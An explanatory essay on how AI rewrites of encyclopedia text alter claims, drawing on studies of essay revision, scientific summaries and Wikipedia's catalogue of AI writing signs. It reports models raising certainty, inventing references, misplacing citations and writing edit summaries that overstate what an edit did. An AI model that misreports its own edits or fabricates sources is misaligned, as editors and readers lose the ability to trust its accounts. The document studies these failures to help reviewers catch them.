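A reader doesn't need to know whether an encyclopedia sentence is true to check whether a rewording changes its claim. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. Suppose a passage reports that a mineral sample holds "roughly 1.5 percent" water, and an AI editor changes this to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true figure is 1.49 percent, the original is right and the rewrite is wrong.

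### Six kinds of change

The edits in this table come from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a study in which language models revised student essays about self-driving cars. Claude Haiku made the last edit and GPT-5 mini made the others.

| What changes | Student's wording | Model's wording | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | They "are likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" | Grammar |
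| Frequency or quantity | "The main cause of these incidents" | "The main cause of many of these incidents" | Grammar |
| Precision | "upwards of 33,000 fatalities" | "roughly 33,000 fatalities" | Grammar |
| Cause | A car hit a tree on a "slippery road" | Poor road conditions, impaired judgment and inattention caused the crash | General revision |
| Attribution | "Those for self-driving cars argue that they reduce the rate of accidents" | "Autonomous vehicles promise to reduce crash rates" | General revision |
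| Direction of a comparison | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Grammar |

The change in precision is easy to miss because the number stays the same. But "upwards of 33,000" means more than 33,000, while "roughly 33,000" could also mean 32,800.

The student who described the crash never explained why it happened, but the model added three reasons. In an article about a real accident, an unsourced remark about the driver's impaired judgment could be harmful.

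The student was reporting what supporters argue, but the model dropped the attribution and presented the argument as the student's own. Models can also add an attribution. When another student wrote that human error causes 81% of crashes, GPT-5 mini credited the figure to "studies" that the student hadn't mentioned.

The effect of these changes on a sentence's sourcing depends on whether the new claim is stronger or weaker. A stronger claim needs more evidence because it rules out more possibilities. This is why the local history no longer supports the bridge's date once "probably" is removed.

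A source usually still supports a weaker version of a claim, but that version tells the reader less. If the sentence became "The bridge probably dates from the 18th century", page 12 would still support it, but the decade would be gone. Weakening a claim can also mislead. "Some people believe the bridge dates from the 1740s" suggests a dispute that no source mentions.

Some rewordings are neither stronger nor weaker. A reversed comparison makes a different claim altogether, and the original source may contradict it.

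Researchers who need to polish text without changing its claims sometimes use a stricter standard than Kaliutau's. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a paper on software that predicts whether reviewers will accept a paper, counts an edit as presentation-only only if every claim keeps its strength and scope and all numbers, citations and attributions stay the same. An edit fails if it adds, removes or changes even one hedge, or turns an aim into an achievement, and every edit in the table would fail this standard.

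### The 86 student essays

The essays are useful because the students wrote them in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each of the 86 university students drafted an argument for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the draft. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own. (They label the Claude model 3.5 Haiku in some places and Haiku 4.5 in others.)

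They used five kinds of instruction:

- General: "Revise the essay."
- Minimal: "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count."
- Grammar: "Revise this essay for grammar."
- Completion: treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay.
- Expansion: expand on the ideas with more detail and depth.

The "minimal" instruction is a request for a rewrite, and it limits only the length. The researchers describe it as making only necessary corrections, but a model could follow it exactly and still replace every sentence.

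The results reflect this. The table compares the students' own revisions with the models' general and minimal ones, all made using the expert's comments. The vocabulary score measures how much the mix of words differs from that of the first draft, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general | Models, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary score | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 for Claude Haiku, above 0.7 for many of GPT-5 mini's essays | 0.57 to 0.62 on average |
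| Adjectives | Typically under 5% either way | Up 57% to 90% | Up 40% to 87% |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% either way | Down 40% to 60% | Down 31% to 56% |

Claude Haiku's vocabulary changed more under the "minimal" instruction than under the general one. The two instructions gave broadly similar results for adjectives and pronouns.

The researchers also counted words that a standard list associates with particular emotions. In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, while the students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. Words associated with trust rose by 17% to 53%. Counting words doesn't show whether a writer agrees with a view or is only reporting it, so these figures are a better measure of the essays' tone than of their arguments.

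Wikipedia articles contain little first-person writing, so a model has few uses of "I" to remove. The adjectives it adds matter more, since some may be praise like "graceful".

#### The grammar-only results

Of the five instructions, the grammar one is closest to basic copyediting. To measure its effect on meaning, the researchers used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists. They then measured how much each essay's list differed from that of its first draft.

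Grammar edits still moved the essays, by an average of 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. But the models had also received the expert's comments, some of which were about claims, evidence and reasoning. A comment asking for a better argument conflicts with an instruction to fix the grammar.

One of the published essays suggests that this conflict affected the results. The student had said little about why people oppose self-driving cars. The student's own revision added a passage about drivers' fear of a malfunction, and GPT-5 mini's "grammar" revision added worries about hacking and lost jobs. Both additions make sense if the expert had asked the writer to explain the opposition.

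When the researchers left out the comments, the movement fell to 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini, and it was 0.010 for Claude Haiku. About two-thirds of the apparent effect of asking Gemini or GPT-5 mini for grammar corrections therefore depended on the comments. The paper's summary mentions that the models had expert feedback when they made grammar edits, but a reader could easily mistake the result for a test of grammar correction alone.

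The comments don't explain the "minimal" results in the same way. On a second embedding, which uses a different scale, Gemini's essays moved 0.312 with the comments and 0.347 without them, while GPT-5 mini's moved 0.294 with them and 0.240 without. When the models were given the comments and asked to expand the essays, Gemini's moved 0.354 and GPT-5 mini's moved 0.383, so rewriting an essay at the same length changed it almost as much as expanding it.

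The embedding distances are good evidence that the models edited more heavily than the students did, but they don't directly show whether a claim has changed. A faithful rewrite in more formal vocabulary can change a text's embedding a lot, while reversing a comparison may barely change it, because most of the words stay the same. Finding out how many claims changed would require comparing the sentences.

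#### The reversed comparison

One student ended an essay by arguing that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Written as inequalities, the two versions are

> Student: benefits ≤ drawbacks
>
> Model: drawbacks ≤ benefits

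Both can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly equal. The model kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the sentence now gives a reason that counts against that conclusion.

The student's sentence had no grammatical error that called for this change. The model may have replaced the informal "perks" and "cons" with more formal words, reversed their order and kept "do not outweigh" between them. Each new word is a reasonable synonym for one of the old ones, so the error is hard to spot when reading quickly.

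The same edit also removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion more certain, and added that America would be ready once the country could introduce the cars efficiently. It inserted a claim in the preceding sentence that tension would last until production costs fell. The expert's comments may have prompted these additions, but the expert is unlikely to have asked for a reason that contradicts the conclusion.

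The researchers say the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count across the 86 essays. In a separate experiment where they did count positions, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those without access to it. This difference may not be due to the model, because participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Most of the heavy users' text was also newly generated, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a model polishes an existing paragraph.

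### Certainty in later models

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a narrower question, whether a rewrite sounds more or less certain than the original. In one example, a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray. Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased the report as if the disease were the established cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong illness.

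The researchers asked five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each paraphrase with its original, with neither labeled, and judged whether one stated the finding with more certainty. It made each comparison twice, once in each order, and the researchers treated contradictory answers as ties.

GPT-5.4 nano changed the level of certainty in 37.5% of its paraphrases, Qwen3 8B in 43%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 48%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 60% and Llama 3.3 70B in 64%. Across these paraphrases and a second task, rewriting the findings as newspaper copy, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often.

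The exact percentages should be read with some caution because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When 129 people rated a sample of the pairs, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings followed the group's average better than a typical individual's did, so using it as the rater was reasonable. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that annotators also often disagreed about whether a rewrite had preserved the overall meaning. Random disagreement could inflate the total number of changes, but it wouldn't explain why most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

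The certainty of the original sentences doesn't fully explain the shift toward certainty either. Very cautious sentences have more room to gain certainty and very confident ones have more room to lose it, so with equal numbers of each, the effects should roughly cancel out. But every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the most cautious findings, while the models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones.

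Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. The researchers tested models on the newspaper task and on paraphrasing radiology reports. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 27% of radiology sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The gap was wider on the newspaper task, where Opus changed certainty in 56% of versions and Haiku in 75%. GPT-5.4 did so in 46% of newspaper versions, slightly more than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Human journalists changed certainty in 24% of their versions of the same findings, although they were writing real articles and may have had other information.

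The researchers also tested repeated paraphrasing, which is relevant to Wikipedia because its articles can be polished many times. Most of the change to scientific findings happened in the first round, but changes to radiology sentences accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. If editors refined a medical article every few months, each small change could look harmless in its own diff.

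Tests on single sentences may overstate how often models change certainty in longer passages. When the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised whole scientific abstracts, they changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the claims that the researchers could match to the original. However, the changes were more lopsided than in single sentences, and every model raised certainty at least three times as often as it lowered it. The researchers have checked this version of their method against human judgments less thoroughly than the single-sentence version.

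A smaller check of complete rewrites was less encouraging. Kaliutau had Gemma 4 31B reword passages of up to about 260 words. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible change in meaning in 20 of them, not counting the change planted deliberately for the experiment. That count may include rewrites that kept their meaning, and the passages came from an AI-generated collection, but this model had clear instructions to keep all the facts and qualifications.

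### Making text easier to read

Belem and colleagues also come closest to testing a readability request. They asked the five models to rewrite sentences from radiology reports in simple language for patients. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 27% of the sentences, depending on the model. They chose half of the 800 sentences for containing words such as "suggests", so the rate in ordinary text could well be lower.

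Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying these sentences than when paraphrasing them. Asking for plain language therefore doesn't seem to make a model especially likely to change hedges. A patient can understand "this may be an infection" as easily as "this is an infection", which is only one word shorter.

Simplifying a sentence can also drop details that are harder to keep. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal text, gives the example of an insurance clause that loses its maximum coverage amount. "The policy covers water damage" is easier to read than a version with a limit and two exceptions, but it gives the customer broader coverage. Most people comparing the clauses were reluctant to call any two sentences equivalent, so the researchers gave them a less absolute scale.

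*JUDGEBERT* also counts it as an error if a simplified text switches between terms for the same thing, such as "automobile" and "vehicle". Writers often vary their terms to avoid repetition, but someone reading a contract could reasonably conclude that the two words refer to different things. The same can happen in an article about closely related species or medical conditions.

Simplification can also add information. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) describes errors by comparing the set of facts in the source text with the set in the simplified text. In simplified notation, with S for the source's facts and G for the generated text's,

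> lost facts = S − G
>
> added facts = G − S

The researchers separate added facts that contradict the source from those the source merely doesn't support. They also have a category for statements that conflict with general knowledge, and note that simplification models strongly tend to add off-topic facts. Wikipedia requires a source for added facts even when they are true.

Counting facts works less well when an edit changes how strongly a sentence makes a claim. If "probably dates from the 1740s" becomes "dates from the 1740s", one person might count one fact lost and one added, while another might count no changes because the date is the same.

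Researchers often score readability separately from accuracy. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025) gives an AI checker separate categories for missing details, information the source doesn't support, grammar and repetition. The scoring instructions in *CARE* (2026) separate meaning, fluency and readability. When scoring readability, the judge may accept minor loss of meaning, but a text that drops essential information should not get a top score.

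Scoring these qualities separately makes sense for research because it shows where a system is failing. But a good readability score is then no evidence that a text kept all its claims. A person who asks a chatbot only to "improve readability" probably assumes the edited text will have the other qualities too.

### Overgeneralised summaries of research

People who want a more readable introduction to an article often want a shorter one too, and shortening it means choosing which details to drop. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines how this affects scientific claims, using 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from scientific and medical journals.

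They checked whether summaries broadened a conclusion by dropping the limits on who or what it applied to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on particular treatments. Llama 3.3 70B left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

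In a study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The new wording presents the association as cause and effect, although it could have arisen because healthier women differ in other ways.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of the three kinds of broad conclusion. When given a simple request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 summaries with at least one, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89, DeepSeek produced 46, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31.

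These totals include some mild changes. "Bariatric surgery was associated with" fewer cancers differs from "is associated with" only in tense, and many readers would treat the two as the same claim. Peters and Chin-Yee counted the change because the past tense limits the result to the people in the study. They also used the original wording as their standard and didn't ask whether the evidence justified a broader conclusion. A Wikipedia editor has to treat a source in much the same way.

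Experts who write short summaries of medical research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch* did better than the models. Their summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. A volunteer without medical training might not match the experts, so the comparison is better evidence of what careful summarising can achieve than of what Wikipedia would get without chatbots.

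Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts, and they recommend Claude for this work. But the evidence for this exception is weaker than this suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions from the 100 medical abstracts, twice as many as the originals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. All ten models are also now old. In Belem and colleagues' later tests, which measured certainty rather than breadth, Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the two models that changed the newspaper versions most.

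The two studies also got different results when they removed randomness from a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common. The tasks and models were different, so both results may be right, but an editor can't count on removing randomness to keep a claim's meaning intact. Many chatbots also don't let users change this setting.

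When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled overall. On the medical abstracts, DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. The instruction also did not mention doses, time limits or the people studied, and a model could drop all of those and still produce a summary in which no single statement looked false.

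## How promotional wording, unsourced statements and new structure get in

An AI rewrite can replace details with other material. Wikipedia's volunteers have recorded such rewrites adding praise, remarks on a subject's importance, opinions attributed to unnamed experts, and new headings and lists.

### From specific facts to general praise

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing illustrates the loss of detail with an imaginary inventor, whose description might change from "inventor of the first train-coupling device" to "a revolutionary titan of industry". An editor can check the original description against a history of the railways, which might show that somebody else made such a device earlier. But no source could settle whether the inventor was a titan of industry, and the phrase would suit a steel magnate or a banker just as well. Wikipedia's volunteers attribute the change to AI's pull towards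 common phrasing, since web pages about famous people are full of general praise.

The real examples vary in how much they show about refinement. In June 2023, the article on Alamata, a district in Ethiopia, gained a description of "a vibrant town with a rich cultural heritage". The passage also outlined what "this article" would explore, so a chatbot probably wrote it from scratch. By contrast, the sentence saying that *Harian Metro* "holds the distinction" of being the first and oldest Malay-language tabloid came from a rewrite of existing text, which turned a fact about dates into an honour.

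An April 2025 version of the article on the Cadillac Sollei, a concept car, mixes praise with checkable facts. One sentence describes the paint as a colour that Cadillac first offered in 1957 and 1958, but ends with advertising about "showcasing the brand's dedication to craftsmanship and historical reverence". The catalogue doesn't show whether this passage replaced an older one.

Most of the catalogue's promotional examples have the same gap, so the volunteers' view that polishing adds praise is based more on their experience than on the examples they print. The measurements are also mixed. Models added many adjectives to student essays, but Huber and Niklaus (2025) found in *CLEAR* no general shift towards positive wording when models improved arguments. Both findings could be right, because an argument against self-driving cars offers less to praise than an article about a town or a company.

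According to the catalogue, older models such as GPT-4 tend to be blatantly positive, while newer ones are more likely to be "subtly positive". Its lists of overused words reflect part of this change. The list for text from 2023 to mid-2024 has 19 words, including "vibrant", "tapestry" and "boasts". The list for text since mid-2025 has only "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing", plus phrases about media coverage. Patrollers can miss "highlighting" more easily than an obvious opinion word like "breathtaking" because it presents the opinion as something already visible in the facts.

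Some additions by recent models are cautious rather than flattering. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) compared requests for plain polishing with requests that also told a model to address a peer reviewer's likely concerns. The models responded to the longer requests by adding qualifications, most of them redundant, though a bare request to "refine" might not have this effect. Two annotators examined 60 qualifications that had no basis in the original text, more than half of them by GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. On Wikipedia, even a sensible caveat needs a source. For example, "historians still dispute the date" is original research if no historian has disputed it.

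### Significance in a closing "-ing" phrase

Chatbots often end a sentence with an "-ing" phrase that claims its subject is important. One version of the article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia says the institute was founded in 1989, "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". An official record could support the date, but the rest would need a source on the history of Spanish statistics that makes the same claim.

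The bridge sentence could gain a similar ending:

> The bridge probably dates from the 1740s, reflecting the valley's growing importance to trade.¹

The phrase has no subject of its own, so it reads as a comment on the date rather than a separate claim. It also seems to come from page 12 of the local history, which deals only with the date.

This is original research, even though it sounds harmless. Trade is a common reason to build a bridge, so the remark may well be true, but this bridge might have served a single estate or a mill. Readers would take the remark for a historian's explanation when nobody has investigated the question. If a historian has written about the valley's trade and connected it to the bridge, an editor can add the statement and cite that work.

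Other examples are even harder to object to. A June 2023 version of the article on Douéra, an Algerian town, gives a census population of 56,998, "creating a lively community within its borders". The population figure doesn't show that the community is lively. In July 2024, an edit to the article on *Lethrinops lethrinus*, a fish from Lake Malawi, added a warning that overfishing, pollution and habitat destruction "could potentially impact their populations". That is true of almost any fish. According to the same passage, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps a list of threatened species, has no specific assessment of this one. A reader could still infer that researchers have identified those threats to it.

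Research supports the volunteers' impression that models favour these phrases, which are called present participle clauses. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, who gave models 500 words of human writing and asked for the next 500. Models trained to follow instructions used these clauses two to five times as often as people did. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the same tendency in conversation, news, academic writing, how-to guides and fiction, except in the Qwen models' fiction.

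Both studies counted "-ing" phrases without judging what they added. "The arch collapsed, killing two people" contains one and is acceptable if a source reports the deaths. An editor can check such a phrase by rewriting it as a sentence, such as "The date of the bridge reflects the valley's growing importance to trade", and looking for that statement in the source.

### Unnamed experts and analysis the source lacks

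A chatbot can also credit an opinion to people it doesn't name. In June 2025, an edit to the article on the Haolai River in China added that the river is "of interest to researchers and conservationists". This is a claim about what people think, so it needs a source that reports their interest, or at least some published research on the river. Without one, the opinion is invented, and readers can't check it because the article doesn't name anyone who holds it.

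Sometimes a view has real sources, but the text exaggerates how many. In an example from Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, the article on the singer María Zardoya says "several publications" have described her work as "bridging worlds through music". Its two footnotes cite a *Time* article whose headline contains the quoted words and a *Los Angeles Times* article whose headline is about her reliving a breakup on stage. Even if both articles use the phrase, two publications are not several. This kind of exaggeration is original research because the count is the editor's own, and it can also breach neutrality by giving the view too much weight.

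Chatbots that can search the web may attribute their own analysis to a named source. The volunteers give the example "Roger Ebert highlighted the lasting influence", which a chatbot might write about a film whether or not Ebert said that. In August 2025, a sentence in an article on an Adelaide restaurant mentioned ABC News coverage of incidents nearby, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue", and cited a reference that did not exist.

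Citing a real source can be just as misleading. Another passage in the catalogue says traditionalists often appeal to the philosopher Edmund Burke's idea of "prescription", and cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*. The book's subject fits, but a search of an online copy for "Burke" finds nothing. A claim with a named source looks better supported than one attributed to "experts", so a hurried reviewer may be less likely to check it.

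Analysis can be original research even when every citation is accurate. A March 2025 draft about the linguist Jacques Blois listed later works that cited him and concluded that they "illustrate Blois' lasting influence". The writer or the chatbot inferred this from the citations. Scholars also cite work they disagree with or mention only in passing, so the claim needs a source that assesses his influence.

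Search can also lead a chatbot to make claims about what it failed to find. One draft says its subject, Matthews Manamela, "keeps much of his personal life private". The volunteers regard such statements as speculation. Finding no interviews about someone's family doesn't show that the person chose to avoid them. Such a considerate-sounding statement would add an unsourced claim about the person's wishes to Wikipedia.

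### Translations that gained new sentences

In March 2026, 404 Media reported that editors had found AI-assisted translations paid for by the Open Knowledge Association, some of which had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

The error rate in translations is a poor guide to how often polishing goes wrong, since a model has to write every sentence anew when it translates but can leave most sentences alone when it corrects spelling. Additions are easier to identify in a translation, though, because it is supposed to make the same claims as the original. Anyone who reads both languages can look for sentences that have no counterpart.

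The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, presented its side in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), published on a Wikimedia blog. In late 2025, the association studied 119 translated articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the AI had introduced and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish the AI's output without reviewing it.

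These figures describe errors that translators caught. The study's translators spent 1,068 hours on the 119 articles, or about nine hours each. A job advertisement quoted by 404 Media expected 5 to 20 articles a week from people working up to 40 hours, or two to eight hours per article for someone working the full 40. Zimmermann told the outlet that the association pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota, but said some problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent.

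Zimmermann also points out that editors have flagged well under 1% of the association's 10,000 articles for such problems, and argues that systematic faults would have led to mass deletions. But the flagged share depends on how many articles people have checked against their sources. If volunteers had carefully checked 200 and found serious problems in 50, the flagged share would be only 0.5%, even though a quarter of the checked articles were faulty. The low figure is better evidence that most articles have no glaring defects than that their citations are sound.

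Translators, rather than the model, may have made the worst additions. In the most serious case Zimmermann describes, a translator added content that was not in the original article and cited a page unrelated to the subject. Zimmermann thinks the AI draft made this bad decision easier to overlook, and that the main risk arises when translators fill gaps or draw inferences. The association now tells translators to include a sentence only if they have checked that its inline sources clearly support it.

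The same uncertainty affects any AI-assisted edit to an article, because a diff shows that a sentence is new but not whether the chatbot wrote it or the person added it afterwards.

### New headings, lists and summaries

Chatbots usually format their answers for a chat window. Their developers often give them standing instructions to use Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists, and that formatting can end up in an article along with the text. Sometimes it displays incorrectly. Two hash symbols mark a heading in Markdown but start a numbered list on Wikipedia, so a June 2025 version of the article on the French village of Villers-Chief shows "Geography" and "History" as list items.

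Broken formatting is easy to fix. Formatting that works can do more harm, because it can change what the article conveys:

- A new heading can make a claim. "Challenges" or "Legacy" suggests that sources have discussed the subject in those terms, and an almost empty section invites somebody to fill it.
- A list can remove the connections between facts. If a paragraph explains that a flood closed the bridge and so the mail went by ferry, separate bullet points for "Flood" and "Ferry" lose the explanation.
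- Bold text makes some facts look more important than others, although the sources may give them equal weight.
- A closing summary can repeat sourced statements without their footnotes and add a judgement of its own.

A March 2025 version of the Panama Canal article follows a formula that the catalogue associates with "Challenges" sections. It says that despite its success the canal "faces challenges", then ends by speculating about how future investment could improve it. A 2023 passage about nurse scientists (nurses trained in research) ends with a summary that says their "structured pathway ensures" that they acquire the necessary skills. A source that lists their degrees wouldn't support that guarantee. The volunteers now associate closing summaries mainly with older models.

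Newer chatbots may instead give the sources a section of their own. A December 2025 draft about the runner Mojtaba Yadegari has a "Media coverage" list of news agencies and what each one covered. Wikipedia articles normally summarise what sources report and cite them in footnotes. This list makes him look important and takes up space that could have gone to facts about his running.

Huber and Niklaus observed similar restructuring under more controlled conditions. They asked models to improve student essays and other short arguments, then examined a sample of the rewrites by one version of Llama 3.1. When an essay already had one claim per paragraph, the model often put a headline above each paragraph. It sometimes used bullet points, but only where they suited the original. When a writer had included references, the model added invented ones.

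The most common change to the longer texts was merging sentences. In the three drafts of the self-driving-car essays, Llama 3.1 averaged 5.5 to 7.8 merges per essay but fewer than 0.5 completely new sentences. An edit can therefore add new material inside an existing sentence, where it is harder to spot than in a new sentence at the end of a paragraph. In an article with footnotes, each merge also requires a decision about where the footnotes go.

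### Footnotes beside the wrong statements

Suppose the article on the bridge contains this paragraph, in which footnote 1 cites the local history and footnote 2 cites a newspaper report about the flood:

> The bridge probably dates from the 1740s.¹ A flood destroyed its eastern arch in 1821, and masons rebuilt the arch in brick.²

A chatbot asked to improve the flow might merge the two sentences:

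> The bridge, which probably dates from the 1740s, lost its eastern arch to a flood in 1821, and masons rebuilt the arch in brick.²

The merged text keeps every fact but drops the citation to the local history, so the date now seems to come from the newspaper. An editor who checks the newspaper won't find the date, and may delete a statement that was properly sourced before the merge. The chatbot could have avoided this by putting footnote 1 right after "1740s". Putting both footnotes at the end would have kept both sources, but readers wouldn't know which one to check for the date.

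A more ambitious rewrite might add a heading and change the order:

> **Resilience and legacy**
>
> The bridge lost its eastern arch to a flood in 1821, and masons rebuilt it in brick.¹ Probably dating from the 1740s, the bridge remains a symbol of the valley's resilience.²

The sentences have changed places, but the footnotes have stayed in their old order. The table shows the result.

| Statement | Source that supports it | Source now cited |
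|---|---|---|
| A flood destroyed the eastern arch in 1821 | Newspaper | Local history |
| Masons rebuilt it in brick | Newspaper, if "it" means the arch | Local history |
| The bridge probably dates from the 1740s | Local history | Newspaper |
| The bridge is a symbol of resilience | Neither | Newspaper |

None of the four statements now has the right source, although the first and third are as accurate as before. The second is now ambiguous because "it" could mean the whole bridge. The heading repeats the unsourced idea of resilience and makes it the theme of the section.

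Nothing in the finished article would look wrong, because Wikipedia's software numbers footnotes in the order they appear, whichever sources they cite. To find the swap, a reviewer would have to open the sources or compare the footnote code in the old and new versions.

Chatbots can also produce numbers that look like footnotes but aren't linked to any. In the article "Cognitive orthotics", AI-generated text had a typed "[3]" at the end of many sentences in a row. The third source was a biochemistry paper unrelated to the subject, the rehabilitation of people with brain injuries. A typed number stays the same when editors add or remove footnotes elsewhere, so even a correct one can later lead readers to the wrong source.

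Miletić and Falk (2026) report in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* that models often remove references when asked to improve a text, but they don't give a count. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers on language technology, using instructions that their colleagues and students gave chatbots, such as "Refine grammar, tone, and readability". GPT-3.5 is an old model, and references in such papers are usually names and years in the sentence, which a model might remove more readily than a footnote.

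The experiment also suggests why someone might not notice the loss. Twenty researchers compared 200 of the original passages with their improved versions. On average, they found the improved versions clearer and more exciting, and saw no significant difference in trustworthiness. Miletić and Falk chose these pairs partly because the two versions differed a lot, and they don't say how many had lost references. Still, the researchers were judging the impression the text made, and a paragraph can seem clear and trustworthy to someone who hasn't checked its sources.

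### Useful rewrites and promotional humans

Some articles need reorganising. Dozens of people may have added sentences over many years, leaving events out of order or the same fact in three places. In Huber and Niklaus's study, two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten argument 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of the texts. They were comparing arguments, not checking encyclopedia citations, but the result suggests that people who ask a chatbot for a better-organised paragraph often get one. If they have the sources open, they can put each footnote back beside the claim it supports.

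People also wrote promotionally long before chatbots. Press releases have listed favourable news coverage for decades, and a company's employee can call its headquarters "iconic" without using AI. The volunteers' catalogue acknowledges this, but says that models reuse the same promotional phrases whatever the topic and drift towards advertising even when the editor has no interest in promoting anything. Promotional wording in an AI edit is therefore little evidence that the editor meant to promote something.

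No single sign proves that a chatbot wrote a passage. Perfect grammar, formal prose and the occasional "Additionally" are all common in human writing. A web address ending in "utm_source=chatgpt.com" is much stronger evidence because ChatGPT adds that code to links, but it shows only that somebody used ChatGPT to find the source, and that person may have written the passage without help.

Experienced people are better at recognising AI text, but they still make mistakes. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly identified AI-generated articles about 90% of the time. According to the guide, an expert who tags ten pages has therefore probably made one false accusation. That holds only if many of the pages the expert examines contain AI text. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits contain AI text and the expert is right about 90% of each group.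 The expert will tag 45 of the AI edits and 95 of the 950 human ones, so about two-thirds of the tags will be wrong. Searching for several suspect phrases first should reduce the proportion of wrong tags, because a larger share of the edits it finds will contain AI text.

An editor can often deal with the content without determining whether AI wrote it. For example, if an article calls a bridge a symbol of the valley's resilience and nobody can provide a source for that claim, the phrase should be removed even if a person wrote it.

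## Why the edit summary does not match the edit

An editor has to notice an unsourced phrase before removing it from an article, and the edit summary may give no sign of it. Both people and chatbots can write such summaries, but chatbots have produced some of the odder examples.

### Three summaries by chatbots

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing quotes three summaries that chatbots evidently wrote for edits of this kind. One is from a 2023 edit to the article on the Indira Gandhi National Centre for the Arts, an Indian cultural institution, and begins with the stray word "ChatGPT". Another is from the article on the 4-metre band, a range of amateur radio frequencies. The third is from a 2025 edit to the article on the film *Anaganaga* and still begins with the label "Concise edit summary:".

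The table splits each summary into separate claims. A patroller could check the claims in the middle column mostly by reading the diff. The claims in the last column are judgments of the result.

| Article | Changes the summary describes | Verdicts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Indira Gandhi National Centre for the Arts | The text now presents the institution's objectives, approach and programmes | Neutral, informative, in line with Wikipedia's guidelines, more encyclopedic, less promotional |
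| 4-metre band | Marked where citations are needed, streamlined the history, added regulatory references for the frequency allocations, focused the equipment section on availability and compliance | More formal, clearer, neutral, reader-friendly, up to encyclopedic standards |
| *Anaganaga* | Reworked the plot section and cut repetition | Clearer, more readable, better flow, more encyclopedic tone |

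The catalogue prints these three edit summaries without the text before and after each edit, so the summaries are the only evidence of what changed, and any of their claims could be true.

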